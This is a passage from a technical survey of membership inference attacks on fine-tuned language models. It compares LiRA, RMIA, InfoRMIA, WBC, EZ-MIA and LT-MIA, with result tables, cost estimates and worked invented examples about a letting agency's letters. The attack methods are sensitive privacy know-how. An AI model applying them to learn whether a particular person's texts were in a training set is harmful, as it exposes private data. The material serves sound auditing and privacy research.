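log Λ = (μ_in − μ_out)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − (μ_in + μ_out) / 2)

Here s is the list of the text's token scores under the target, and μ_in and μ_out are the average lists for models trained with and without the text. If the tokens vary independently, this is a weighted sum in which each token's weight is its average shift from training divided by the variance of its score. A surname that every model trained on the letter learns gets a large weight and "the" gets almost none, whereas averaging the losses weights them equally.

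The inverse covariance matrix Σ⁻¹ accounts for correlation between tokens. If two tokens each shift by d with standard deviation σ, and their correlation is ρ, the squared distance between the member and non-member averages, in units of the noise, is 2d² / (σ²(1 + ρ)). When the tokens are two halves of one surname and always rise and fall together, ρ is 1 and the squared distance is d² / σ², the same as for a single token.

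Rossi and colleagues tested the method on the Pythia model, fine-tuned for seven epochs, and on a small LSTM trained from scratch. The table gives the TPR at an FPR of 0.01%. "Separate" means that members and non-members have their own variances, and "shared" means that they have the same ones.

| Treatment of token losses | Pythia, separate | Pythia, shared | LSTM, separate | LSTM, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
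| Averaged into one number | 2.7% | 4.1% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Kept apart, assumed independent | 2.4% | 20.7% | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| Kept apart, with correlations | 13.8% | 18.8% | 0.15% | 0.87% |

The 87-fold improvement over plain LiRA was on the LSTM, where plain LiRA did no better than chance. On the fine-tuned Pythia model, plain LiRA found 2.7% of members, and the version with correlations and shared variances found about seven times as many. The version without correlations did slightly better still, and its lead was larger at an FPR of 0.1% (37.0% against 31.0%). For fine-tuned models, most of the gain seems to come from weighting tokens individually and sharing the variances. With shared variances, modelling dependence between tokens helped only on the LSTM. With separate variances, it also raised the TPR on Pythia from 2.4% to 13.8%.

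Those texts were ordinary conversations, but Rossi and colleagues also planted sequences of random tokens. Even plain LiRA found about 90% of these sequences in the fine-tuned Pythia at an FPR of 0.01%. Random sequences are a worst case, so an auditor can use them to get an upper estimate of the leak.

### A token-level successor to RMIA

Tao and Shokri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Membership Inference for Granular Quantification of Memorization*, replace RMIA's count of beaten texts with a continuous score, which they call InfoRMIA:

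score(x) = log [p(x | θ) / p(x)] + KL(p(z) ‖ p(z | θ))

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the target's probabilities for the population have moved from the references'. It is the same for every text tested against one target, so it doesn't affect their ranking. With a single reference, the first term is the reference score.

The token-level version applies the formula at every position and uses the rest of the vocabulary as the population, so the attacker needs no population texts. The divergence therefore differs between positions. In an invented example with three possible tokens, the references give them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the target gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the first token is the actual one, the first term is 1.10 and the divergence is 0.37, so the token's score is 1.46. The score for a whole text is the average over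 its tokens. The attacker needs the models' full list of next-token probabilities, which is more than the plain reference score requires.

Tao and Shokri fine-tuned GPT-2 on random halves of AG News and of ai4privacy, a set of texts containing made-up personal details, and attacked it with one reference model trained on another random half. The table gives the AUC, with the TPR at an FPR of 1% in parentheses.

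| Data, epochs | LiRA | RMIA | InfoRMIA, whole text | InfoRMIA, by token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, 1 | 0.795 (3.6%) | 0.839 (0.0%) | 0.843 (23.0%) | 0.836 (20.2%) |
| AG News, 4 | 0.882 (9.0%) | 0.945 (0.0%) | 0.945 (16.2%) | 0.942 (20.6%) |
| ai4privacy, 1 | 0.630 (3.8%) | 0.643 (6.6%) | 0.644 (10.6%) | 0.620 (9.0%) |
| ai4privacy, 4 | 0.782 (10.4%) | 0.821 (26.0%) | 0.822 (27.2%) | 0.804 (23.2%) |

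RMIA and InfoRMIA have nearly identical AUCs, as expected if they rank texts almost alike. RMIA's TPR of zero on AG News is probably due to ties. Every text that beats the whole population scores exactly 1, and if more than 1% of non-members score 1, no threshold can separate them from the members that also score 1. All the TPRs in the table are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests about 500 members per test, so differences of a few points mean little.

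The token-level version has a slightly lower AUC than the whole-text version in all four rows, so the extra divergence term doesn't help classify whole texts. Its advantage is showing where in a text the evidence lies. On AG News, names of people and works of art had the highest average scores. On ai4privacy, which marks personal details, the private tokens scored slightly lower on average than the rest, and at least two of the ten highest-scoring texts contained no private tokens. A high score for a whole text can therefore reflect memorised wording that reveals nothing sensitive.

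On AG News after one epoch, using four reference models instead of one raised InfoRMIA's AUC from 0.843 to 0.878 and LiRA's from 0.795 to 0.864. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the four-reference InfoRMIA found 12.0% of members and LiRA found 1.8%.

### LiRA with thousands of models

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of reference ensembles on language models in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*. They trained GPT-2 models with 10 million to 1 billion weights from scratch on samples of C4, a large collection of web text. The largest training set had about 50 million documents, or 20 billion tokens. Most attacks used 128 shadow models, and each document was in the training data of half of them. Each model was trained for one pass over its data, with 20 training tokens per weight, a common rule for using training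 compute efficiently.

Under these conditions, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 and did not rise or fall steadily with model size. It was 0.592 for the model with 10 million weights, 0.699 for the one with 85 million and 0.553 for the one with 1 billion.

Adding shadow models gave diminishing gains. On a model with 140 million weights, going from 1 to 8 models trained on the document (2 to 16 in total) raised the AUC by 13.3%. Going from 8 to 64 raised it by 7.6%, and from 128 to 256 by 0.2%. RMIA did better than LiRA with 4 such models (0.643 against 0.594) but worse with 64 (0.658 against 0.678). LiRA's AUC was 0.678 with the plain loss and 0.576 with the logits that help on images.

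The low AUCs are largely due to the single pass over a huge dataset. When Hayes and colleagues trained the 140-million-weight model on about 500,000 documents, the AUC was 0.604 after one epoch, 0.864 after two, 0.944 after three and close to 1 from the thirteenth. Fine-tuning usually makes several passes over a small dataset, so these results are a better guide to it than the limit of 0.7. They are still an imperfect guide, because a fine-tuned model starts from weights that already predict text well. In Tao and Shokri's tests, the attack with four reference models had an AUC of 0.878 on GPT-2 fine-tuned for a single epoch.

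Hayes and colleagues also tested how stable the decisions about individual documents were. They trained 127 target models with 302 million weights each on the same 500,000 documents, changing only the order of the data, and attacked all of them with one set of 128 shadow models. The AUC varied little across targets (0.752 ± 0.007). If the attack labels a document "member" for a share q of the targets, its verdicts for two random targets differ with probability 2q(1 − q). This flip rate is 0 when the verdict is the same for every target and 0.5 when the verdicts are evenly split.

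At an FPR of 2%, 18.4% of members had verdicts statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss: between 52 and 75 of the 127 target models flagged each one. A flip rate of at least 0.4 was more common, occurring in 39.8% of members. Only 0.03% and 0.2% of non-members met these two criteria, respectively. At an FPR of 0.1%, about 15% of the correct "member" verdicts were statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. Training order is one likely cause, since documents that a model saw late in training were easier to detect.

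A positive verdict can be strong evidence of membership even if the attack flags the document in only some training runs. Its weight depends on how often the attack would flag the same document if it had been left out of training. If a member is flagged in half of all runs and the same text would be flagged in 1% of runs as a non-member, a positive verdict multiplies the odds of membership by 50. Hayes and colleagues conclude that a positive verdict on such a document is luck and carries about as much weight as a coin toss, but their experiment kept the training set fixed, so it did not measure how often the document would be flagged as a non-member. The instability does show that a negative verdict is weak evidence, because another run on the same data could easily have flagged the document.

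They also tested whether the 140-million-weight model would repeat the 1,000 documents with the highest LiRA scores, 713 of which were members. Given the first 50 tokens of a document, the model had at most a 0.67% chance of producing the next 50 exactly, and for most documents the chance was negligible. An attacker can therefore detect that a model was trained on a document it would almost never reproduce.

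It is unknown how much of this instability carries over to fine-tuning. Fine-tuned copies of one base model start from the same weights, which should make them more alike, but the order of the data still varies between runs.

### What the references cost

The table lists the number of training runs and forward passes needed to test one text. A forward pass is one run of one model over one text.

| Method | Models to train | Forward passes per text |
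|---|---|---|
| Pretrained reference | none | 2 |
| Neighbour attack | none | about 101 |
| SPV-MIA | 1 fine-tuned | about 42 |
| One oracle reference | 1 fine-tuned | 2 |
| RMIA with four references | 4 fine-tuned | 5 |
| Multivariate LiRA (Rossi and colleagues) | 63 fine-tuned | 64 |
| LiRA (Hayes and colleagues) | 128 trained from scratch | 129 |

The counts for the neighbour attack and SPV-MIA come from *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026). RMIA also needs one pass per model over each population text. With 1,000 population texts, four reference models and the target model, that is 5,000 passes, but the attacker makes them only once.

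Attacks that don't train a reference model can end up using more computation than attacks that do. A training step takes roughly as much computation as three forward passes, so fine-tuning a reference for three epochs on 10,000 texts takes as much as about 90,000 passes. The neighbour attack uses 99 more passes per text than an oracle reference, so it uses more computation in total after about 900 texts.

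*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) links an attack's strength to how close the reference is to a version of the target model trained without the text. The model's owner can build the closest reference because they have the training recipe, data and hardware. Auditing with multivariate LiRA would cost the owner about 63 times as much as the original fine-tuning, which may be affordable for a small model. An outsider has to find similar data first and would do better with RMIA and one to four references.

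Only large laboratories can afford to train an ensemble of models from scratch, and even they are limited in how many they can train. Hayes and colleagues considered a stricter stability test that would keep one target fixed and retrain the whole set of shadow models 128 times. The test would have required 16,384 models, about four times as many as all their other experiments combined, and they did not run it.

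## Comparing the two models token by token

Every extra reference model costs a training run. Several attacks from 2026 keep the single pretrained reference and its two forward passes, and try to get more evidence out of the numbers that those passes produce. The per-token reference score is the average, over the text, of each token's difference

Δ = loss under the reference − loss under the target

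which is positive where fine-tuning made the token more likely. The new attacks replace that average.

### What the differences look like

Chen and colleagues examined about 10 million of these differences from the Pythia-2.8B model they had fine-tuned on Khan Academy texts. They used 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, whose average gains were 0.393 and 0.331. Most of the differences were close to zero, and a few were very large. Among the members' tokens, 1.77% had differences more than three standard deviations from the mean, about six times the 0.3% expected for a Gaussian. The excess kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are and is zero for a Gaussian, was above 18.

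The longer tail contains the tokens that gained most from fine-tuning, and there the curves for members and non-members almost coincide. Chen and colleagues explain that a token must occur many times in the fine-tuning set to gain that much, so it is usually a domain term. In the letting agency's letters, "deposit" would be one, and letters outside the set contain it too. An attacker who flagged texts by their largest single gain would therefore learn almost nothing about membership.

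Members and non-members differ most clearly in the opposite tail, among tokens to which the target gives a *higher* loss than the reference does. The members' curve is shifted slightly towards zero there. The probabilities at each position must add up to 1, so when fine-tuning raises the probability of domain terms, it lowers the probability of other words. If the text containing one of those other words was in the fine-tuning set, training on that text limited the drop. These drops in probability are smaller than the gains in the other tail, but there are more of them.

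A plain average handles this mixture badly because a text of 512 tokens contains only about nine of the extreme tokens, too few for their variation to cancel out. If each gained 6 (an invented figure), a text with five more of them than another would have an average 0.059 higher. That difference is almost as large as the average effect of membership, 0.062.

### Voting over windows

Chen and colleagues' attack, Window-Based Comparison (WBC), replaces the average with a vote among short stretches of the text.

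1. The attacker runs both models over the text and records the loss on every token.
2. The attacker takes the first w tokens, adds up their losses under each model, and awards this window to the model with the lower total.
3. The attacker moves the window along by one token and compares again, until it reaches the end. A text of n tokens has n − w + 1 windows.
4. The attacker calculates T(w), the share of windows that the target won.
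5. The attacker repeats steps 2 to 4 with ten widths and averages the ten shares to get the score.

The widths are 2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 11, 15, 21, 29 and 40 tokens, spaced in roughly equal ratios, so half of them are 8 tokens or shorter.

A domain term with a huge gain will win every window it falls in, but a window won by a mile counts the same as one won by a hair. The price is that the vote ignores the size of every difference, including the informative ones. Statisticians measure this trade-off by the relative efficiency of the sign test, which counts directions, against a test based on the mean:

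efficiency = 4 × f(0)² × variance

Here f(0) is the height of the distribution at its centre. For a Gaussian the efficiency is 2/π, or 0.64, so counting signs would need about 1.6 times as much data as averaging. Heavy tails inflate the variance but barely change f(0), which favours counting signs. Chen and colleagues put the efficiency at 2 to 5 for the contamination they observed.

Without the vote on signs, the windows would add almost nothing. Away from the ends of the text, every token falls in the same number of windows, so averaging the window totals gives almost the same result as averaging the tokens. On the Khan Academy texts, the full attack had an AUC of 0.837, compared with 0.705 without the signs and 0.703 for the plain ratio of losses.

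### Scoring the target's mistakes

Another way to avoid the domain terms is to ignore the tokens that the target already predicts well. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, keep only the error positions, where the target's most likely next token is not the actual one. About half the tokens in their ablation tests were error positions. Their attack, EZ-MIA (EZ stands for "error zone"), adds up the positive differences at these positions to get P and the sizes of the negative ones to get N. The score is

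EZ = P / N

A score of 3 means that the increases in log-probability from fine-tuning add up to three times the decreases. Unlike a sum, the ratio isn't higher just because a text's probabilities change a lot. Differences of 0.1, 0.2 and −0.1 give a ratio of 3, and so do differences of 1, 2 and −1, although the second sum is ten times the first. If fine-tuning lowers no token's log-probability, the attacker calls the text a member. Ilić and colleagues checked 2,000 texts for this and found no such case.

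HT-MIA, a third attack, compares the two models only on hard tokens, meaning those with a low probability. This is similar to EZ-MIA, since a token to which the model gives a low probability is rarely its top prediction.

Min-K%, an older attack that uses a text's least likely tokens but no reference model, had AUCs between 0.518 and 0.600 across Chen and colleagues' eleven datasets, hardly better than the loss attack's 0.510 to 0.592. Selecting hard tokens is therefore not enough without a reference model to estimate how hard they were before fine-tuning. The selection can also be too strict. When Ilić and colleagues kept only tokens outside the target's top five guesses, 26% of the tokens remained and the AUC of the EZ score fell from 0.895 to 0.876. When they kept only tokens outside the top ten, 19% remained and the AUC fell to 0.855. The stricter rules presumably discarded useful evidence.

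### A worked example

Suppose the fine-tuning set included a tenant's letter to the letting agency containing the sentence "My deposit paid for the neighbour's trombone lessons", and that each word is one token. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Token | Loss, reference | Loss, target | Δ | Target's top guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| My | 2.0 | 1.9 | +0.1 | wrong |
| deposit | 4.5 | 0.5 | +4.0 | right |
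| paid | 5.0 | 5.4 | −0.4 | wrong |
| for | 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.1 | right |
| the | 1.1 | 1.3 | −0.2 | wrong |
| neighbour's | 6.0 | 5.7 | +0.3 | wrong |
| trombone | 9.0 | 8.4 | +0.6 | wrong |
| lessons | 3.0 | 2.7 | +0.3 | wrong |

The differences add up to 4.8, so the plain average is 0.6, and "deposit" supplies five-sixths of it.

Two window widths are enough to illustrate WBC. The target wins five of the seven two-token windows, a share of 0.71, and loses "paid for" (−0.3) and "for the" (−0.1). It wins four of the five four-token windows, a share of 0.80, and loses "paid for the neighbour's" (−0.2). The score is the average of the two shares, 0.76.

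For EZ, the attacker drops "deposit" and "for". Of the remaining six tokens, four moved up by a total of 1.3 and two moved down by a total of 0.6, so the score is 1.3 / 0.6, or about 2.2.

If the letter had not been in the set, the six error tokens might each have gained 0.2 less. If the letter were still a member but the base model had already given "deposit" a high probability, that word might have gained only 0.6.

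| Score | Member | Same letter, not in the set | Member, "deposit" gains 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| WBC (widths 2 and 4) | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| EZ | 2.2 | 0.55 | 2.2 |

The plain average responds more to the domain term than to membership, and ranks the non-member in the third column above the member in the fourth. The other two scores ignore the change in "deposit" and fall when the letter is removed from the set. The example favors these two scores. Eight tokens give the vote very few comparisons to count, and the attacks need far longer texts to be reliable.

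### How well the vote works

Chen and colleagues compared WBC with thirteen other attacks on six synthetic and five real datasets, using 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members from each. They report an average AUC of 0.839 for WBC against 0.754 for the strongest competitor, and a TPR at 1% FPR of 14.6% against 5.2%. The averages of their eleven published results are slightly different: 0.844 against 0.749 for AUC, and 13.0% against 5.9% for TPR at 1% FPR. SPV-MIA is the strongest competitor on both measures in these averages. The table shows five datasets, with Pythia-2.8B as the target. Each cell gives the AUC, with the TPR at 1% FPR in parentheses.

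| Dataset | Plain reference score | SPV-MIA | WBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan Academy | 0.692 (4.5%) | 0.695 (4.9%) | 0.837 (14.6%) |
| XSum | 0.796 (1.8%) | 0.789 (2.0%) | 0.903 (13.7%) |
| Amazon Reviews | 0.804 (1.5%) | 0.812 (8.5%) | 0.901 (16.3%) |
| CC-News | 0.820 (1.3%) | 0.804 (5.6%) | 0.906 (8.3%) |
| WikiText-103 | 0.591 (1.4%) | 0.592 (2.8%) | 0.784 (2.8%) |

WBC has the highest AUC on all eleven datasets, by a wide margin on most. Its lead at low false positive rates is less consistent. On WikiText-103, at an FPR of 1%, it found no more members than SPV-MIA and fewer than a classifier trained on several loss statistics, which found 3.5%. On Reddit posts, it found 6.7% of members and SPV-MIA found 6.2%.

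The vote is less accurate on short texts. When Chen and colleagues cut the Khan Academy texts to 64 tokens, WBC's AUC was 0.606 and the loss ratio's was 0.544. WBC's AUC rose to 0.825 at 384 tokens and 0.833 at the full length. At an FPR of 1%, WBC found 1.9% of members at 64 tokens and 13.5% at 512.

Both scores detected members better when the target model was larger. On the same texts, WBC's AUC was 0.942 for a Llama model with 3 billion weights and 0.961 for GPT-J with 6 billion. At an FPR of 1%, WBC identified 56.6% of members for GPT-J, compared with 12.6% for the loss ratio. Both scores had an AUC of 0.505 for GPT-2, so WBC does not help when the target has memorised almost nothing.

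### How well the error score works

Ilić and colleagues tested EZ-MIA on passages of exactly 128 tokens from three datasets. They fine-tuned each target on 10,000 passages for three epochs and kept the version with the lowest loss on held-out data. They updated all of GPT-2's weights but used LoRA on the larger models, which makes them leak less. They ran SPV-MIA's published code unchanged. Each cell again gives the AUC and the TPR at 1% FPR.

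| Dataset, target | Plain reference score | SPV-MIA | EZ-MIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText, GPT-2 | 0.810 (5.2%) | 0.899 (17.5%) | 0.984 (66.3%) |
| WikiText, Llama-2 | 0.623 (2.5%) | 0.780 (5.4%) | 0.771 (9.4%) |
| AG News, GPT-2 | 0.773 (2.0%) | 0.879 (18.1%) | 0.950 (39.4%) |
| AG News, Llama-2 | 0.844 (3.8%) | 0.898 (15.8%) | 0.961 (46.7%) |
| XSum, GPT-2 | 0.961 (14.7%) | 0.927 (31.4%) | 0.993 (82.6%) |
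| XSum, Llama-2 | 0.799 (5.5%) | 0.756 (5.3%) | 0.840 (17.6%) |

On WikiText with GPT-2, EZ-MIA uses the same two forward passes as the plain score but finds nearly thirteen times as many members. At an FPR of 0.1%, it still finds 14.0% of members, against 1.8% for SPV-MIA. SPV-MIA has the higher AUC in one row, WikiText with Llama-2, but EZ-MIA finds more members there at an FPR of 1%.

Ilić and colleagues then tested twelve more combinations of datasets and models, and EZ-MIA had the highest AUC in all of them. On the Enron emails, it had AUCs of 0.72 to 0.89 but TPRs of only 1.7% to 3.4% at an FPR of 1%.

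They also examined the attack's mistakes on the larger GPT-2-XL, using 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members of XSum at their natural length. At an FPR of 10%, the non-members it wrongly flagged averaged 94 tokens, compared with 363 for all non-members. The flagged texts had a mean difference of +0.41, compared with +0.02 for all non-members. Ilić and colleagues attribute this to a reference that happened to predict these texts poorly. Chance probably contributes too, because a ratio based on the 46 errors in a short text varies more than one based on 189, so short texts are overrepresented at both ends of the ranking. Tests with passages of equal length don't reveal this problem. An attacker whose texts vary in length could reduce it by setting a separate threshold for each range of lengths.

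The members that EZ-MIA missed were longer than average (430 tokens against 354), and fine-tuning had made them less likely overall, with a mean difference of −0.15. They may be unlike the rest of the training set. A text's difficulty mattered little by itself. When Ilić and colleagues sorted the texts into quarters by the reference model's perplexity, the AUC ranged only from 0.878 to 0.924.

### Letting a classifier find the pattern

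WBC and EZ-MIA each apply a rule that their designers chose. In *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues (2026) introduce LT-MIA, which trains a classifier to find the rule. Labelled examples are easy to make, because anyone who fine-tunes a public model on public texts knows which texts are members. Shokri and colleagues' shadow models use the same idea, but an attacker trains them to imitate one particular target, whereas LT-MIA trains its classifier once and applies it to targets that were not used in training.

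For the training data, they fine-tuned ten transformer models (the standard design for language models) on three collections of text, which gave 30 combinations and 540,000 labelled texts. At each of 128 token positions, the classifier receives 154 numbers:

- 45 describe the target's output, such as the loss on the actual token, its rank among the target's guesses, and the scores of the twenty most and twenty least likely tokens.
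- 45 describe the reference's output in the same way.
- 64 compare the two, including the difference in loss and the rank that each model gives to the other's favourite tokens.

The classifier is a small transformer with fewer than 500,000 parameters. It reads the positions in order and learns how much weight to give each one. The attacker needs the full list of next-token scores from both models, which is more than WBC or EZ-MIA requires. The reference model must also have the same architecture as the target.

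Ilić and colleagues tested LT-MIA on seven other transformers and on three models with different architectures. Mamba keeps a running summary of the text instead of using attention, RWKV replaces ordinary attention with a linear recurrence, and RecurrentGemma combines recurrence with attention over nearby tokens. The four test datasets, one of them Python code, were also new to the classifier. The table gives average AUCs and the TPR at 1% FPR.

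| Targets | Plain reference score | EZ-MIA | LT-MIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven transformers | 0.760 (5.6%) | 0.887 (23.0%) | 0.908 (37.5%) |
| Mamba | 0.892 (34.6%) | 0.931 (52.6%) | 0.963 (56.9%) |
| RWKV | 0.915 (30.8%) | 0.971 (43.9%) | 0.972 (59.3%) |
| RecurrentGemma | 0.800 (9.4%) | 0.915 (27.3%) | 0.936 (39.9%) |

The classifier transfers to designs it has not seen. Its higher scores on them reflect the targets more than the classifier, because the simple loss attack also improves, from 0.622 on the transformers to 0.867 on Mamba. Those three targets had evidently memorised more. Ilić and colleagues fully fine-tuned all three but used LoRA on three of the seven transformers. However, comparing only fully fine-tuned models of similar size narrowed the gap in LT-MIA's AUC only slightly, from 4.9 points to 4.3.

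Variety in the training data mattered more than quantity. With 18,000 texts from a single combination of model and dataset, the classifier's AUC was 0.998 on that combination and 0.796 on new ones. With the same number of texts spread over 30 combinations, its AUC was 0.862 on those combinations and 0.860 on new ones. A classifier trained on one model presumably learns to treat that model's quirks as signs of membership.

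Reading the tokens as a sequence helped too. In an ablation on unseen combinations, the transformer had an AUC of 0.925, compared with 0.875 for a simpler network that first averaged the 154 numbers over all positions. Another simple network that kept every position separate scored 0.877, so the benefit seems to come from weighting the positions differently in each text. Features that compare the two models were the most useful. Scrambling them lowered AUC by 0.390 on transformers, while scrambling the target's own features lowered it by 0.259.

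LT-MIA does not always perform best. On WikiText with Pythia-6.9B, its AUC was 0.796, compared with 0.911 for EZ-MIA. Ilić and colleagues suggest that large models have already seen Wikipedia during pretraining, so fine-tuning changes them little, which would weaken any reference-based attack. That can't be the whole explanation, since EZ-MIA did well with the same two models. LT-MIA's classifier may have learned a pattern that doesn't fit this target.

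### Why direction beats size

In the ablations of both WBC and EZ-MIA, counting the signs of the differences between the two models worked better than adding up their sizes. Averaged over several datasets, the version of WBC that counts signs had an AUC of 0.835, against 0.728 for the version that averages window totals. Taking the median or the minimum of the window totals gave 0.818 and 0.825, so limiting the influence of outliers recovers most of the benefit.

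At the error positions, Ilić and colleagues found an AUC of 0.877 for the mean difference, 0.895 for the EZ ratio and 0.904 for the share of tokens whose probability rose. The last score is WBC with one-token windows, applied only to errors. They kept the EZ ratio for EZ-MIA, despite its slightly lower AUC, because of its theoretical properties.

Chen and colleagues' finding about the lower tail also helps explain why the EZ score works. The score's denominator, N, sums over only the tokens that lost probability. Members' tokens lose less probability, so N is smaller for members and the ratio is higher.

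The two accounts disagree about large gains. Ilić and colleagues compared members' and non-members' differences at error positions after removing the gap between their means, and found larger gains for members at the 90th percentile (0.70, against 0.49 for non-members). Chen and colleagues found that the two groups' curves almost overlapped at large gains. The conflict may be partly due to different definitions of a large gain. Chen and colleagues describe the far end of the curve over all tokens, where domain terms dominate, and a 90th percentile is much less extreme. Restricting the comparison to errors would also remove many of the domain terms that the target has learned to predict.

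### Why errors carry more evidence

Ilić and colleagues base their argument for using the error positions on how training works. A training step on a text raises the model's raw score for the actual next token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. This factor is 0.05 when p is 0.95, and 0.95 when p is 0.05. Scores for tokens that the model already predicts well therefore barely change, whether or not the text is a member. The increase is large at errors, and only members receive it directly.

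The prediction was tested by counting how often the actual token ranked higher among the target model's guesses than among the reference model's. For GPT-2 on WikiText, at positions where the target predicted the wrong token, this happened 69.1% of the time for members and 51.8% for non-members, a gap of 17.3 points. At positions the target predicted correctly, the gap was 4.3 points. Two other models, one of them tuned on code, showed the same pattern.

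This test exaggerates the contrast between errors and correct predictions. When the target predicts correctly, it ranks the actual token first, so the rank can have improved only if the reference ranked that token lower. If both models are correct, the rank cannot improve for any text, which shrinks the gap regardless of what training did. Comparing the AUC of the same score on each kind of position is fairer, and gives 0.895 for errors and 0.797 for correct predictions. Errors give a stronger signal, but correct predictions still carry plenty of evidence, which EZ-MIA discards.

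The argument also leaves out some of the strongest memorisation. A position counts as an error only if the target's top guess is wrong, so a token that fine-tuning raised to first place drops out of the score. This does seem to happen, since members had 173 errors on average and non-members 189. Another problem is that every fine-tuning text containing a hard token raises that token's probability sharply. The gradient explains why the probabilities of hard tokens change a lot, but separating a member's effect from that of similar letters still depends on the member's token being rare elsewhere in the fine-tuning set.

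### Why windows help when the extremes are scattered

Chen and colleagues' measurements don't support the explanation that WBC succeeds because models memorise phrases and a window catches a phrase whole. They divided the average spacing between extreme tokens by the spacing that random placement would give, and got 1.049 for members and 1.053 for non-members. The spacing was therefore close to random in both groups.

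The spacing of the extreme tokens is weaker evidence against a phrase-level signal than it looks, because most of those tokens are domain terms. Chen and colleagues describe the membership effect as a small gain on more tokens, and the spacing of the extremes shows little about where those tokens lie. Shuffling each text's per-token differences before sliding the windows would settle the question. If the AUC did not drop, the signal would not depend on which tokens are adjacent. Their ablations don't include this test.

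Windows can help even if the evidence is scattered. Most differences are close to zero and have nearly random signs, but a vote among single tokens counts each of them as much as a clear gain. Summing the differences over three or four tokens lets one clear gain outweigh two or three meaningless ones, and voting among the windows then limits the effect of outliers. Chen and colleagues found that widths of 3 and 4 worked best. On the Khan Academy texts, using ten widths instead of only width 4 raised the AUC by just 0.003 from 0.834, but raised the TPR at 1% FPR from 12.6% to 14.6%.

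Their theory of why wide windows do worse has a gap. Let p be the chance that the target wins a window from a member, and suppose the chance is one half for a non-member. In a text of n tokens, Chen and colleagues give the power of the vote as proportional to

(p − 0.5)² × n / (w × p × (1 − p))

They write that doubling w could raise p − 0.5 by 40% and still reduce the power by 30%. But the formula squares p − 0.5, and 1.4² / 2 is 0.98, so the power would hardly change. When the signal is weak, their formula gives no reason to prefer a width of 4 to a width of 32. In the experiment, though, the AUC was 0.834 at width 4 and 0.702 at width 32.

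The assumption about non-members is a more likely cause. Domain adaptation gives non-members an average gain of 0.331 per token, so the target has the lower loss in more than half of their windows, and in a larger share as the windows get wider. Once it has the lower loss in every window of many members and non-members, those texts tie at the maximum score. The results for wide windows are consistent with such ties, since with only widths of 18 and above, the AUC on three datasets was between 0.75 and 0.80 but the TPR at 1% FPR was exactly zero. WBC may therefore be weaker against a target that has adapted very strongly to its domain, unless the attacker first subtracts a typical gain from every token.

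### Comparing the attacks with each other

None of the three papers tests WBC against EZ-MIA or LT-MIA. The closest comparison is between two separate sets of experiments on Pythia-2.8B, each with 10,000 members, three epochs of full fine-tuning and the same learning rate. Chen and colleagues used texts of 512 tokens, and the LT-MIA experiments used 128.

| Experiments | Attack | WikiText-103 | XSum |
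|---|---|---|---|
| WBC, 512 tokens | Plain reference score | 0.591 (1.4%) | 0.796 (1.8%) |
| WBC, 512 tokens | WBC | 0.784 (2.8%) | 0.903 (13.7%) |
| LT-MIA, 128 tokens | Plain reference score | 0.645 (1.0%) | 0.862 (12.0%) |
| LT-MIA, 128 tokens | EZ-MIA | 0.867 (1.6%) | 0.911 (43.0%) |
| LT-MIA, 128 tokens | LT-MIA | 0.944 (49.2%) | 0.975 (65.3%) |

LT-MIA looks strongest, but the plain score is also higher in the second set of experiments, so those targets were easier to attack. WBC's AUC exceeded the plain score's by 0.19 on WikiText and 0.11 on XSum, and EZ-MIA's exceeded it by 0.22 and 0.05, so neither had the larger gain on both datasets.

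The same attack can give very different results in two sets of tests. In the LT-MIA experiments, Ilić and colleagues reran EZ-MIA on fully fine-tuned GPT-2, with half the earlier learning rate. At an FPR of 1%, the TPRs on AG News and XSum were 40.8% and 86.8%, close to the original 39.4% and 82.6%. On WikiText, the TPR fell from 66.3% to 5.8%, although the AUC fell only from 0.984 to 0.971. Across all seven transformers, EZ-MIA found between 0% and 8.2% of WikiText members.

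The small test size is a more plausible explanation than the lower learning rate, which did no harm on the other two datasets. EZ-MIA's TPRs on the transformers are all multiples of 0.2%, which suggests about 500 members and 500 non-members per test, so an FPR of 1% allows only five false alarms. A handful of unusual Wikipedia passages with very high scores would be enough to push the threshold above almost every member's score. The plain reference score also did poorly on WikiText, with TPRs between 1.0% and 1.8%. With so few non-members, an FPR of 0.1% allows no false alarms, so the results at that rate deserve little weight.

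WBC and EZ-MIA use the same two forward passes, so anyone who has stored the token losses and the target model's top predictions for one test set can calculate both scores in minutes and compare them directly.

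## Testing for a person or a dataset instead of one text

The attacks described so far judge one text at a time. Sometimes the attacker has many texts from one source, such as one tenant's letters or a publisher's archive, and wants to know whether the owner used that source at all. The attacker can then average the texts' scores, which can combine many weak pieces of evidence into strong evidence.

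### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose, using invented numbers, that letters in the letting agency's fine-tuning set have a mean reference score 0.05 per token higher than letters outside it, and that scores in both groups have a standard deviation of 0.25. If the scores are normally distributed, testing a single letter gives an AUC of only 0.56.

If the attacker averages the scores of n letters by the same tenant, the gap between members and non-members stays at 0.05. If the scores vary independently, the standard deviation of the average falls to 0.25/√n, so the gap measured in standard deviations grows with the square root of n. It is 0.2 for one letter, 1 for 25 letters and 2 for 100.

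One person's letters are not independent, though. A tenant who always writes about the heating, in the same turns of phrase, has letters that all gain a lot from domain adaptation, or all gain little. Averaging cannot remove what the letters share. If any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the average is

s × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

where s is the standard deviation for one letter. However many letters the attacker has, this never falls below s√ρ. With a correlation of 0.1, even a thousand letters are worth fewer than ten independent ones.

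| Letters averaged | AUC, independent | TPR at 1% FPR | AUC, correlation 0.1 | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 1.7% | 0.56 | 1.7% |
| 25 | 0.76 | 9.2% | 0.65 | 3.7% |
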